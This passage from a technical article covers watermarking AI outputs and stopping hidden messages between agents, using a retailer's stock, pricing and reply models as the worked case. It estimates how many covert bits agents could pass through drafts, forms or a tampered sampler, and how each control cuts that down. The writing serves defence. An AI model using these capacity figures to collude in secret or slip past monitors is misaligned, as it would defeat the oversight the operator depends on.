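- *PVMark* (2025) lets a provider prove that it ran the detector correctly without revealing the key. The provider publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the key in advance, so it can't later disown a harmful text by testing it with a different one.
- *DHMark* (2026) uses a public key for checking and a secret key for sampling. Anyone can check a text, but the public key doesn't reveal the secret one.

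Neither method shows that a payload is harmless. Somebody the public trusts still has to inspect the software that decides what goes into it.

### A worked deployment

Suppose a retailer runs a stock agent and a pricing agent, and a separate model writes to customers. The retailer wants a watermark on the customer replies but doesn't want the agents to exchange hidden messages. It could arrange the system as follows:

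1. Each agent drafts its message in free text. A trusted model without access to confidential data reads the draft and fills in a form with 1,000 possible values.
2. Ordinary software checks the form against the stock database and sends only the form to the other agent.
3. The writing model sees the customer's question and the completed forms, but not the agents' drafts or private data.
4. A trusted machine supplies the keyed random draws for the reply, which adds the watermark. Nothing rewrites the reply afterwards.
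5. A verifier replays every reply with the same key before it goes out.

In the table, a draft and a customer reply are each assumed to be 500 tokens long, with every token a choice between two options. The table gives their budgets at 0.8 and 0.08 bits per token, using the observer's entropy for the draft and the sampling entropy for the reply.

| | 0.8 bits per token | 0.08 bits per token |
|---|---|---|
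| **Watermark on the customer reply** | | |
| Entropy available | 400 bits | 40 bits |
| Tokens for 20 bits of surprisal | 25 | 250 |
| Tokens for an even chance of detection with Zamir's score | About 100 | About 7,600 |
| Tokens to name one of a million users | 50 | 500 |
| **Hidden messages** | | |
| Agent's draft, if the other agent could read it | 400 bits | 40 bits |
| Completed form | Under 10 bits | Under 10 bits |
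| Tampered sampler in the reply, without replay | 400 bits | 40 bits |
| Tampered sampler in the reply, with replay | About 10 bits | Up to about 10 bits |

The detection figures are based on a false positive rate of one in a million, and the attribution figures are based on the same chance of accusing any innocent user. Attribution therefore needs about 40 bits, 20 to identify the user and 20 to achieve that error rate.

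At 0.8 bits of entropy per token, identifying the user takes only a tenth of the reply's entropy, and a simple detector would recognise the watermark in almost every 500-token reply. At 0.08 bits per token, identifying the user takes all the entropy in an average reply, so many replies would have too little. Even an ideal detector could then find a distortion-free watermark in at most 96% of replies, and Zamir's score would miss it in nearly all of them.

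The tenfold cut in entropy does much less to prevent collusion. If the agents could read each other's drafts, they could still make 13 choices among eight prices in a single message. The form already limits them to three such choices at either entropy rate, and the database check removes most of those. Making the drafts predictable therefore gives the retailer almost no extra protection, and it loses the watermark if it makes the replies predictable too.

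The form's limit applies to each message, so the retailer also has to limit how many messages the agents exchange, because thirteen unchecked forms could carry a 128-bit encryption key. The database can't check fields that require judgement, so the retailer should measure the steganographic gap for forms that contain them.

Replay doesn't protect against a writing model that has learned to signal secrets. If the retailer keeps confidential data out of the model's context, the model can reveal only information from the forms, the customer's question and its training. The retailer should still vary the forms' contents in a test environment and check that the reply's wording doesn't reveal anything the customer isn't supposed to know.
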